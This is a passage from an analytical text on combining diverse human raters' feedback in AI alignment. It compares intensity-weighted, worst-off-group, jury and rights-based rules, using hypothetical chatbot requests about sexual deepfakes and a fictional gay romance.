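Before comparing groups' scores, a developer should check that higher scores from each group indicate more serious harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures for this and applies them to the DIVE images. Since nobody can observe an image's true severity, the researchers compared each group's scores with other judgments, including the safe-or-unsafe verdicts of trained raters following written guidelines and the scores of all the other DIVE raters.

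Suppose trained raters judge as unsafe 20% of the images that a group scored 1, 50% of those it scored 2 and 80% of those it scored 3. The group's higher scores then mean more severe harm. If the figure is 50% for both 2s and 3s, the difference between a 2 and a 3 carries no information about severity as the guidelines define it. The first measure, monotonic precision area, is higher when the percentage judged unsafe rises steadily with the group's score, and lower when it falls as the score rises. The second, weighted recall area, is higher when a group scores unsafe images above safe ones. Both run from 0 to 1.

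These are the results for sexual images, with the trained raters as the yardstick:

| Group | Scores rise with severity | Scores separate unsafe from safe |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Men | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 |

Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men for sexual, violent or biased images, which counts against dismissing either sex's scores as careless or uninformative. When they divided raters more finely and looked at all the images together, the Latinx and East Asian groups could tell unsafe images from safe ones about as well as other groups, but their finer gradations of severity matched the guidelines least well.

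Which groups looked unresponsive depended on the standard used for comparison. When Mishra and colleagues compared ratings with those of the other raters instead of with the guidelines, Black groups had the lowest results on both measures. They suggest that the crowd may miss distinctions that people from historically marginalised groups notice, and that the guidelines may cover those harms better. A low result can therefore mean either that a group misunderstood the scale or that it sees something the standard leaves out, so the researchers warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

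They also analysed the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected, measuring a comment's severity by how other raters judged it. Scores tracked severity best among people aged 18 to 24. The relationship was weaker among people who said religion was important to them, a group that Kumar and colleagues had found more likely to give high toxicity scores. High scores from that group were therefore a weaker sign that other people would find a comment severe.

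But a group can pass this check and still use the scale differently. In simulations, Mishra and colleagues lowered a proportion of raters' scores, and the first measure hardly changed because the scores stayed in mostly the same order. So the check can't show whether women's higher average scores in DIVE reflect more harm or just a habit of choosing higher numbers.

### More harm, or higher numbers for the same harm

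Survey researchers have faced this problem for decades. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live longer than people anywhere else in India, yet they report the most illness. People in Bihar, which has much poorer medical care, report the least. Using these reports to decide where to send doctors would favour Kerala over Bihar, where the need is greater.

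King and colleagues' solution is to have people rate imaginary characters, described in short stories called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale they use for themselves. Because everyone reads about the same situation, differences in their ratings show differences in how they use the scale.

In 2002, King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexican respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Respondents also rated how much say five fictional characters who lacked clean drinking water had. One of them, Moses, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below his. When King and colleagues placed each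 person's answer relative to their ratings of the five characters, Mexican respondents ranked above Chinese respondents.

A developer could adapt this to a question such as "How harmful would a sexual deepfake of you be to you?" Suppose women average 4 and men average 3. Both groups also rate the harm to a character who sleeps badly for a week after a sexual deepfake of her appears, and then recovers. If women rate that harm 3 and men rate it 2, the gap probably comes from how they use the scale. If both rate it 2, women probably do expect more harm to themselves than men do.

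The method assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for the characters as for themselves, and that they all understand each character's situation as involving the same level of harm. The second assumption is reasonable for access to government but less plausible here, because people may disagree about how bad a week of lost sleep is. If women think it is worse than men do, the correction would remove a real difference. The correction would be even less suitable for a question about how harmful deepfakes are in general, because the groups might disagree about the anchors for the same reasons they disagree about deepfakes.

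Several kinds of evidence together would be more convincing than vignettes alone. If women also give higher scores to harms that affect both sexes equally, such as a stolen phone, it becomes more likely that women and men are using the scale differently. Trade-off questions can also help because they don't use the scale. If women would accept six stolen phones to avoid one sexual deepfake and men would accept only three, a tendency to give high scores can't explain the difference. The answers could still mean that women mind phone theft less, so researchers would need to ask about several harms.

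None of these methods would work well if raters set the top of their scale at the most extreme example they could think of. King and colleagues note that such "self-anchoring" scales fail when people know different amounts about the extremes. Jiang's stretching has a similar weakness, because a rater who knows what happens to victims of sexual deepfakes may have a different idea of the worst possible harm from someone who has never heard of them.

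### Whether feelings can be compared at all

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that we can observe what two people choose or say, but cannot test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than the other's. Economists had often argued that moving money from rich to poor increases total satisfaction. Robbins thought such transfers might be good policy, but that this argument for them rested on a value judgement science couldn't prove.

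In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) retells a story about a high-caste Brahmin who claims to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but could see no scientific way to refute him. The online magazine Mises Wire points out that Robbins did not call such comparisons meaningless. He chose to treat people as having equal capacities for satisfaction, and regarded this as an ethical choice. On this view, a developer who counts one rater's −6 as six times another's +1 is also making an ethical choice and should say so.

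The economist John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes and history. Harsanyi thought that when two people react differently to the same event, the difference has causes, such as upbringing and biology, that we could in principle learn about. Comparing feelings would then be difficult but not arbitrary. For (c), a rater would have to imagine being the celebrity, with her career and her fears, instead of asking how they themselves would feel.

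Raters may not know enough to imagine how serious a harm is for someone else. Jiang and colleagues cite the philosopher Miranda Fricker's example of a man who has never been stalked and doesn't see stalking as harmful, because a woman who has experienced it can't describe it in terms he understands. If many raters are in his position, their imagined comparisons will be wrong in the same direction, so averaging them won't correct the error.

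Harsanyi also proved a theorem that intensity-weighted rules often rely on. It assumes that each person, and the planner who decides for them, chooses consistently between gambles, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. Under these assumptions, the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of people's preferences. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, as Peitler and Schlag point out. Relative utilitarianism sets them by giving everyone's preferences the same range. This is a convention about fairness, much like Robbins's choice to treat people as equals, and it doesn't require anyone to find out who feels more strongly.

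In 1970, Sen proposed a middle position called partial comparability. He used the example of Nero enjoying himself while Rome burned. If we couldn't compare welfare between people at all, we couldn't say that the fire reduced total welfare, because Nero's pleasure might be enormous. Sen thought we could rule out such extreme exchange rates between one person's welfare and another's without knowing the exact rate. An option is better overall if it has the higher total at every plausible rate, but if the ranking depends on the rate, the totals don't settle which option is better.

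For (c), let *r* be the number of supporter's units that one objector's unit is worth. The total for helping is then:

55 − (45 × 6 × *r*) = 55 − 270*r*

Refusing has the higher total whenever *r* is above about 0.2. To favour helping, a developer would have to believe that a supporter's unit is worth almost five of an objector's. If rates from one half to two seem plausible, refusing wins at all of them, so the developer does not need to know the exact rate. If the objectors had rated helping −2 instead of −6, refusing would win only when *r* was above about 0.6. Because 0.6 is inside the plausible range, the developer would have to find better evidence about the raters or choose by some other principle.

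## Adding up intensities and protecting the worst-off group

Suppose a developer has solved the measurement problems and can treat one objector's −6 as six times as strong as one supporter's +1. An intensity-weighted rule picks the reply with the highest total, so the model would refuse request (c), to find existing sexual deepfakes of a celebrity, because helping scores 55 − 270 = −215 and refusing scores 0.

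### When a minority prevails

Let *q* be the minority's share of the raters, and let *k* be how many times stronger its feelings are than the majority's. The minority prevails when

*qk* > 1 − *q*, which is the same as *q* > 1/(1 + *k*)

| How many times stronger the minority feels | Share it needs to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

The objectors to (c) make up 45% of the pool, so they would prevail even if they felt only 1.3 times as strongly as the supporters. The result also depends much less on who is in the pool. Under majority rule, the model helped with (c) once more than a third of the raters were men. Under the intensity-weighted rule, it would refuse even if every rater were a man, because 30% of the men object and a refusal requires objections from only 14% of the pool.

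Request (d), the love story about two fictional men, has the same ratings, so the model refuses to write it too. A rating of −6 records how strongly someone feels but not why, so the rule treats disapproval of a romance that injures nobody, as in (d), the same as concern about an injury, as in (c).

Philosophers have long used cases like (d) against utilitarianism. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, recounts one from Bernard Williams, in which most citizens are so prejudiced against a small minority that they find its presence disagreeable. Adding up everyone's feelings could favour removing the minority, and the case for removal gets stronger as the minority gets smaller. Chang also cites Amartya Sen's comparison of two societies with identical levels of satisfaction, one where a poor person has gained from a tax on a rich person and another where the poor person has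 gained by torturing the rich one for pleasure. Anyone who judges societies only by satisfaction has to call these two equally good.

### Leaving out preferences about other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving external preferences out of the total. An external preference is about what other people should have or how they should live, while a personal preference is for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. Chang repeats Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes Black students. The applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he has contempt for Black people, which is an external one.

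Dworkin defends the proposal in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) by imagining a community where many people adore Sarah and want her preferences to count twice. A constitution that gave Sarah double weight would obviously treat people unequally. But if officials give everyone equal weight and also count her admirers' disappointment whenever she misses out, Sarah still gets more than other people. Dworkin makes the same argument about a Nazi who wants Jews to have less. He says utilitarianism appeals to us because it treats people as equals, so it can't also be used to satisfy a wish that they be treated unequally.

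The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring the admirers' wishes fails to treat *them* as equals. Dworkin replied that discarding a preference differs from discarding a vote. Someone whose only vote for Sarah is discarded has nothing left, but someone whose extra preference about Sarah is discarded still has all their other preferences counted. Chang accepts Dworkin's distinction but thinks parts of the defence go too far. A utilitarian can count political beliefs they think are false without contradicting themselves. But doing so makes them partly a "political pollster" and lets whichever illiberal views are popular influence the result.

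The proposal works well for (d). The objectors' preferences are about what other people read, so the developer leaves them out. If all 55 supporters want such stories for themselves, the total becomes +55 and the model writes the story. Objectors who just don't want to read such stories don't have to ask for them.

The same filter also removes the preferences of the 45 objectors in (c), which are external because the objectors are upset about what happens to somebody else. The total is again +55, so the model helps, which is alarming. The filter could reverse the result for (a), a sexual deepfake for public posting. If 94 raters object on the depicted person's behalf and six want such images for themselves, only the six remain in the calculation. The depicted person's own objection is personal, so the filter would keep it, but it isn't counted because she isn't a rater.

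Some of the objections to (c) may be partly personal. Women in the Crest survey were more likely than men to worry about someone making a deepfake of them, and a woman who objects to (c) may be thinking of her own safety as well as the celebrity's. For refusal to win, about a fifth of the objectors' total strength (55 out of 270) would have to be personal, and it would be hard to find out whether it is. Dworkin discusses a similar problem with people who dislike seeing pornography on the street, whose reasons mix taste, hopes for their children and moral disapproval. Dworkin thinks better surveys couldn't fully separate these reasons, because our words for motives aren't precise enough.

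In such mixed cases, Dworkin would allow a restriction if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. For example, a city could confine shops selling pornography to certain streets if customers didn't have to travel much further than they would for stereo equipment. A person who can't get a chatbot's help with (c) doesn't seem to suffer serious damage either. But a reader who wants the story in (d) might also find one elsewhere, so a developer who relied on this test alone could refuse both requests.

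A narrower filter separates the two requests better. According to Chang, the economist John Harsanyi originally excluded moral preferences and antisocial ones, such as sadism, envy and malice, but kept preferences based on sympathy. Distress on the celebrity's behalf would then count against (c), but moral disapproval would not count against (d). However, sympathy is unequal, which was Dworkin's point about Sarah. If 45 raters care about a popular singer and only five care about a woman they have never heard of, the total for helping is −215 in the singer's case and 95 − 30 = +65 in the other woman's, so the model would protect only the singer. Harsanyi later agreed with Dworkin that all external preferences should be excluded, including kind ones.

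The objections to (c) are better treated as evidence about whether the celebrity will suffer. Dworkin accepts that a government could restrict pornography if it caused violent crime, because that reason doesn't depend on anybody's disapproval. Similarly, 45 raters who think the celebrity will suffer are making a claim about her that may be true. If it is, her suffering counts regardless of how many people sympathise with her. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn more generally in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people's reported preferences, once combined, may not reflect welfare or what is morally acceptable.

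### Counting the people a request affects

A developer could weight people by how far the request affects them instead of sorting preferences by motive. The developer would multiply each person's strength of feeling by their weight, which is zero for people the request doesn't affect. This breaks anonymity, a standard requirement in voting theory that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether anonymity should apply to AI training, where some raters may deserve more weight because they have more experience.

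Economists call what happens to the celebrity in (c) an externality. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) says that an AI system creates one when it affects people who haven't agreed to it and aren't compensated. A system that serves only its operator takes account of these people only as far as the operator cares about them.

The calculation therefore needs to include the celebrity, even though she never rates anything. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that "dedicated others" might represent people whose preferences are hard to obtain, such as small children. Past victims of sexual deepfakes could represent depicted people in this way. A developer could also use surveys like Brigham and colleagues', in which respondents answered as the person shown. Either method could misjudge a particular person. *Aligned with Whom?* points out that someone who acts on a mistaken idea of what others want becomes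 a dictator rather than an altruist. If a depicted person has made her wishes known, those should replace the estimate.

The table below combines the two ideas, on the assumption that all the supporters' preferences are personal, all the objectors' are external, and the harm to the celebrity is −100 on the raters' scale.

| What the developer counts | Total for helping with (c) | Total for writing (d) |
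|---|---|---|
| All the raters' preferences | −215 | −215 |
| Only the raters' personal preferences | +55 | +55 |
| The same, plus the depicted person | −45 | +55 |

The model refuses (c) and writes (d) only in the last row. But the −100 is invented, and at −50 the model would help with (c). The result also depends on the size of the rater pool, which makes no sense. If the developer recruited 1,000 raters instead of 100, there would be 550 supporters and still only one celebrity, so the total would favour helping by 450.

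This happens because the calculation counts a gain for every supporter of the request, when only the person making it gains. For a single request, the developer should compare one user's gain with the harm that one more viewer does to the celebrity. If the user gains 1 and the celebrity loses 6, the model refuses, however many raters there are. For a policy covering many requests, the developer should add up all the users' gains and all the harm to the celebrity.

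Someone also has to decide what counts as being affected. An objector to (d) could say that knowing such stories exist causes them real distress. Dworkin describes a dilemma in which defining harm as only physical or financial damage excludes too much, but including any distress makes almost anything that people want to ban count as harmful. Giving distress a small weight helps only while the objectors are few. At a tenth of full weight, the 45 objectors to (d) count for 27 and the model writes the story, but if 80 of the 100 raters objected, they would count for 48 and outweigh the other 20. Chang makes the same point about external preferences, arguing that unless their weight is zero, a large enough crowd will always prevail.

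### Exaggeration

A rule that counts strong feelings more gives people a reason to exaggerate them. If the 55 supporters of (c) each reported +5 instead of +1, helping would score 275 − 270 = +5, and the model would help.

Limiting the scale doesn't solve the problem of exaggeration. On a scale from −10 to +10, everyone who wanted to influence the result would choose one end or the other. Helping would then score 550 − 450 = +100. If everyone exaggerates as much as the scale allows, the intensity-weighted rule becomes majority rule.

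Conitzer and colleagues describe a remedy that works for a single score, which is to take the median, or middle score, instead of the average. Three raters score a response out of 10. One thinks it deserves a 3, and the others give it a 6. If the developer takes the average, honest ratings produce a 5, but the first rater can lower this to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 either way, so the first rater gains nothing by lying. But the median ignores how far away the other scores are. The median rating of helping with (c) is +1, and it would still be +1 if the objectors said −600.

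Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, one rater who misreports their preferences when comparing outputs can make a method designed to maximise average satisfaction perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, a rater who disagrees with everyone else tries to influence the trained model by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. Since the other raters express no view on this feature, the training method relies on the dishonest rater's comparisons to judge it.

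They also prove that preventing this can greatly reduce average satisfaction. A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting. With *k* raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average satisfaction, or 1% for a pool of 100. The proof uses a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater can be terrible for the other 99, and choosing between two fixed options is terrible when everyone would prefer a third. This worst case needn't arise when helping and refusing are the only two options.

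Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of a reply. It also guards against errors by assuming the least favourable values consistent with the data. Raters can then gain only a little by lying, and less as each makes more comparisons. If the number of raters also grows, the model approaches the one that would maximise average satisfaction. These guarantees hold only if the model can adjust each feature independently. That is a strong assumption for (c), where a reply can't both help the user find the images and protect the celebrity.

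Another approach is to make raters trade off influence between harms, for example by giving each rater 100 points to divide among them. But this gives raters a new reason to misreport. Someone who objects to (a), (b) and (c) but expects the model to refuse (a) and (b) anyway may put all 100 points on (c). The points then reflect which decisions the rater thinks are close, rather than how serious they consider each harm.

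The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed an alternative called quadratic voting. Each person receives credits, and casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and six cost 36. Each additional vote costs roughly in proportion to the number already cast. People buy votes until the next one isn't worth its cost, so a person who cares six times as much as someone else will tend to buy six times as many. If raters of (c) behave this way, the objectors cast 270 votes and the supporters 55, so the model refuses without anyone having to report a number honestly.

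Quadratic voting also reduces the advantage of people with a single concern. With 100 credits, a rater who cares only about (d) can cast ten votes on it, while someone who divides the credits equally among (a), (b) and (c) can cast about 5.8 on each. The first rater has 1.7 times the influence per request, compared with three times under an ordinary points budget. But raters can still save their credits for close contests, and groups can agree to spread their votes among many people to use fewer credits. The celebrity has no credits, and the objectors to (d) can cast as many votes as the objectors to (c).

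### Training for the worst-off group

The worst-off-group rule doesn't add everyone's satisfaction together, but picks the behaviour that is best for whichever group would fare worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this rule into a training method. Developers often don't know which groups their raters belong to, so the method starts by finding them:

1. It begins with several reward models, one for each group it is looking for.
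2. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. It checks which group the language model currently serves worst, trains the language model a little in that group's favour, and repeats.

The final step also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

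In the first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. They generated comparisons for two artificial groups. The majority group, which made up 80% of the data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority group wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

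They then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on choices that GPT-4 made while role-playing raters with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, an ordinary reward model correctly predicted about 70% of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

For three pairs of groups, Chakraborty and colleagues next measured how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences.

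| Pair of groups | Group | New method | Ordinary training, equal groups | Ordinary training, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Larger | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First | Smaller | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | Larger | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second | Smaller | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | Larger | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third | Smaller | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The group that was smaller in the ten-to-one version gained 10 to 15 points compared with ordinary training with unbalanced groups, and the larger group lost nothing. Each test used 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but the smaller group's gain appeared in all three pairs. Balancing the groups before ordinary training, a simpler remedy, achieved a good part of that gain.

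These experiments are most encouraging for disagreements where one reply can please everybody, as a short positive review can. No reply to (c) can do that, because the model can't both find the images and refuse to find them. If the groups are the supporters and the objectors, helping leaves the objectors at −6, while refusing leaves both groups at 0, so the model refuses under the worst-off-group rule. It refuses (d) for the same reason.

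Grouping the raters by sex doesn't change this. In (c), helping gives women an average of −3.2 and men −1.1. In (d), if the objectors are 30 men and 15 women, as in the earlier example, helping gives women an average of −1.1 and men −3.2. Refusing gives both sexes 0 in both cases.

### What the worst-off-group rule depends on

The rule's result can depend on how a developer draws the groups. Suppose only ten of the 100 raters object to (c), five women and five men, still at −6 each. If the developer groups raters by sex, women and men each average (45 − 30)/50 = +0.3, so the model helps. If the ten objectors form their own group, that group's average is −6, so the model refuses. Even a single objector could block the request if the developer treated that person as a group.

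Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups at two in their larger experiment, where the simulated raters did come from two groups. After four rounds, the method had sorted all of them correctly. Real raters may differ about deepfakes, politics and length of reply at once. A method that can find only two groups may separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, and split the objectors to (c) between the two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes a more flexible method, PAL, which places people's preferences in a shared space and can learn a reward function for each person or subgroup. A developer who used PAL with the worst-off-group rule would still have to decide whether one person can count as the worst-off group.

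*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers should state whether success is defined by the judgements of the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Under a rule that protects the worst-off group, that choice can determine the result before any ratings are collected.

The rule's result also depends on where each group's scale starts. The calculation for (c) gave everyone 0 when the model refused. Suppose instead that people get 0 from whichever reply they reject, supporters get 1 from help, and objectors get 6 from a refusal. If the model helps with probability *p*, supporters average *p* and objectors average 6(1 − *p*). The lower average is highest when the two are equal, at *p* = 6/7, so the model helps about 86% of the time. On this scale, a refusal satisfies objectors so much that they average as much as supporters even though the model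 rarely refuses.

A third possibility is to measure regret, meaning how far each group falls short of what it would get from its favourite reply.

| What the developer measures | How often the model helps with (c) |
|---|---|
| Gain or loss compared with refusing | Never |
| Satisfaction, with 0 for the reply a person rejects | 86% |
| Regret | 14% |

All three rows describe the same raters, grouped into supporters and objectors, and the results for (d) are identical. Pairwise comparisons can't show which row is right, because they reveal only differences between replies, not how well off anyone is to begin with. Regret has the advantage of using only those differences, but it still requires comparing one group's shortfall with another's.

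*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a family of rules that compromise between adding up intensities and protecting the worst-off group. The rules decide whose feedback to collect when a developer can afford only a limited amount. The developer gives each group a weight and chooses a number, ρ, that sets how much extra priority goes to groups that are doing badly. When ρ is negative enough, the best allocation is the same as under the worst-off-group rule, whatever the weights. A developer who fully protects the worst-off group therefore cannot favour a group for any other reason, such as being the usual target of sexual deepfakes.

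In a small example, ninety raters support (c) and ten object. Refusing leaves everyone at 7, while helping raises supporters to 8 and lowers objectors to 1. Helping totals 730 and refusing totals 700, so the model helps. A compromise is to add up the logarithms of these numbers instead, which makes a loss count for more when it leaves someone badly off. Helping then scores 187 and refusing 195, so the model refuses.

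Raters still have a reason to misreport under these compromises. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF too. Under a worst-off-group rule, the obvious strategy is to appear worse off than anyone else.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the developer choose openly whose views decide a case. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item. The developer then specifies a jury's make-up, and the system predicts how jurors of that kind would judge the item. Conitzer and colleagues outline a similar design, which predicts ratings for a simulated sample of the people affected and combines them using whatever rule the developer prefers.

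A jury of six women and six men would include 5.4 objectors to (c) on average, so it would usually favour helping. With nine women and three men, the average rises to 6.3, a narrow majority for refusing. The second jury would include only about 4.5 objectors to (d), so it would usually favour writing the story. Many people would want that result, but it depends on women being more tolerant of the story, which might not be true in a different population.

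A developer could also choose a different jury for each kind of request. For (a) to (c), the jury could include several past victims of sexual deepfakes, who know what the harm is like. However, predicting a victim's judgement accurately requires data from victims, and an ordinary rater pool may contain hardly any.

### Many small pleasures against one grave harm

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that challenges adding up satisfaction at all. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injuries won't get worse if the rescuers wait until it ends, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at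 once, no matter how many people are watching.

An intensity-weighted rule can't guarantee this. If an hour of shocks is a million times as bad for Jones as missing part of the match is for one viewer, the rule leaves him there once more than a million people are watching. In (c), some number of mildly pleased viewers would likewise outweigh the celebrity's suffering, however great it is.

Chang discusses a reply by the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought such examples were too unrealistic to test a moral theory. Hare said that real Nazis never had desires intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that even weak desires would outweigh it if enough people had them. Such large numbers are realistic for sexual deepfakes, because images of a famous person can attract a very large audience.

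Scanlon's alternative is to compare people's complaints one at a time. Jones's complaint about being left in pain is far stronger than any single viewer's complaint about missing 15 minutes of football, so we should help Jones. But if we never added anything up, it would be hard to explain why we should save five people from drowning instead of one. Alex Voorhoeve, among others, has defended a middle position called limited aggregation, which lets us add up weaker claims against a stronger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. For example, many broken legs might together outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches could.

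To apply this to (c), a developer could ignore any claim less than a tenth as strong as the strongest claim on the other side. If the harm to the celebrity is −100 and each user's pleasure is +1, the model refuses whether there are 50 users or 50 million. But the result depends on whether the developer looks at one viewing or all of them. One extra viewing might harm the celebrity no more than it pleases the user, while thousands together could do her grave harm. Since training sets how a model responds to all such requests, the fairer comparison is between all the harm she would suffer if the model complied and what any one user would lose if it refused.

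Critics say limited aggregation conflicts with choices we accept in ordinary life. Alastair Norcross pointed out in 1997 that most of us accept higher speed limits for convenience, although we know some people will die because of them. Defenders can reply that nearly everybody benefits from faster roads and shares the risk, so each person might reasonably accept that risk in advance. That reply doesn't justify helping with (c), because the users get the pleasure while the celebrity bears the harm.

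The cut-off is harder to defend. A claim worth exactly a tenth of the celebrity's would count in full, and one slightly weaker would count for nothing. A long series of harms, each slightly less serious than the one before, raises another problem. At every step, it seems that enough of the lesser harms could outweigh one of the greater. Together, these steps imply that enough missed goals could outweigh a crushed hand, even though limited aggregation rules out weighing the two directly. Defenders have to reject one of the steps or deny that the comparisons can be chained together.

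Limited aggregation also makes (d) harder to get right. With a cut-off of one fifth, a reader's +1 is too weak to count against an objector's −6, so one person's disapproval could block the story no matter how many readers there are. To avoid this, the developer must first decide that disapproving of what other people read doesn't give anyone a claim against those readers.

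## Rights as limits on what preferences can decide

Under a rights-based rule, the model declines a request if helping would violate someone's rights, however many raters want it to help. For every other request, the developer can combine the raters' preferences using any of the earlier rules.

Suppose a developer decides that helping with request (c), finding existing sexual deepfakes of a celebrity, would violate the celebrity's rights. The developer then rules out the helpful reply before counting any votes. In the earlier example with three replies, that leaves one that declines and explains the harm and one that refuses bluntly. All 100 raters prefer the one that explains, so the 55 to 45 split no longer matters. The developer also doesn't need to know whether one rater's −6 is really six times another's +1, but does need to know which acts violate a right, whose right it is, and whether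 that person has agreed.

### Mill, Dworkin and Nozick

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against someone only "to prevent harm to others". Other people's disgust isn't enough. Mill imagines a country where the Muslim majority, sincerely disgusted by pork, bans everyone from eating it. The ban persecutes no religion, since no religion requires people to eat pork, but Mill still condemns it because what people eat is their own business. He adds that offence at someone's opinion doesn't count equally with that person's own feeling for it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse doesn't count equally with the owner's wish to keep it. The same reasoning protects the reader in request (d), the love story about two fictional men.

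Mill was a utilitarian who thought rights deserved protection because protecting them served people's long-term interests. A developer who relies on Mill therefore has to show that an act does harm. Harm is easy to show for (a), a sexual deepfake made for public posting, but harder to show for (b), one made for private viewing, if the depicted person never finds out.

Dworkin described rights in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) as "political trumps held by individuals". A low trump beats any number of high cards in other suits, and a right similarly defeats the argument that most people would be better off without it. In Dworkin's account, a government may still override a right for reasons such as protecting other people's rights or preventing a catastrophe.

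Dworkin was writing about what governments may do to citizens, so applying his view to a company's chatbot extends it. His defence of reading pornography in private doesn't commit him to supporting help with (c), because the celebrity objects to being used, not to what other people read.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than as goals themselves. Suppose a user promises to delete ten sexual deepfakes of classmates if the model makes one of a teacher. A model that aimed to minimise violations would accept, but one that treated rights as side constraints would refuse, because the teacher hasn't agreed to suffer for the classmates' sake. Refusing also makes practical sense, because the model can't check that the ten images exist and accepting would invite more such offers.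 Nozick left open whether a constraint could be violated to avert a moral catastrophe.

### A conflict with what everyone prefers

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen proved that even a tiny set of personal rights can conflict with a preference everybody shares. His example involves two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Mr A, a prude, would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Mr B read it. Mr B would most like A to read it, because the idea amuses him, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

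| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr A | Nobody reads it | A reads it | B reads it |
| Mr B | A reads it | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

If the choice is between A reading the book and nobody reading it, A should decide, so "nobody" beats "A reads it". If it is between B reading it and nobody reading it, B should decide, so "B reads it" beats "nobody". But both men prefer A reading it to B reading it, so "A reads it" beats "B reads it". Each outcome therefore loses to another, and none is best.

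The proof applies beyond the book example. Suppose there are four outcomes, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*. One person has the right to decide between *x* and *y*, and another has the right to decide between *z* and *w*. From best to worst, the first person ranks the outcomes *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person's right puts *x* above *y*, and the second's puts *z* above *w*. Both people prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*. Together these form a circle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z*, *z* beats *w* and *w* beats *x*. A similar argument covers cases like the book, where the two choices share an outcome. So no rule that accepts every possible set of preferences can always respect both people's rights and every unanimous preference.

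Nozick replied that rights remove some outcomes from the choice rather than rank them, and a society then chooses among those left. A exercises his right not to read the book and B exercises his right to read it, so B reads it, although both would have preferred that A read it. This keeps the rights but gives up the guarantee that a unanimous preference will prevail. The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people could trade their rights instead, so that A could agree to read the book if B promised not to.

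Giving up unanimity does little harm in this case, because the conflict comes from each man's external preference about what the other reads. If each man's preferences concerned only his own reading, A would leave the book alone, B would read it, and neither would have a complaint. Sexual deepfakes create less of a problem because the depicted person can waive her right, which is also why Gibbard's trade works. If she consents to the picture, it isn't a sexual deepfake. But she isn't one of the raters, so even if all 100 of them wanted the model to help with (c), a rights-based rule would still require it to refuse.

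### The right at stake in a sexual deepfake

Many people who object to sexual deepfakes cite lack of consent. Brigham and colleagues asked respondents to explain their judgements of AI videos of themselves, and lack of consent was the most common reason for finding it unacceptable to create a video. One respondent, considering a sexual video that a partner had made for pleasure, wrote that nobody should make content in another person's likeness without their consent. Fewer respondents, under a quarter, said sexual videos violated their bodies even though the videos were synthetic.

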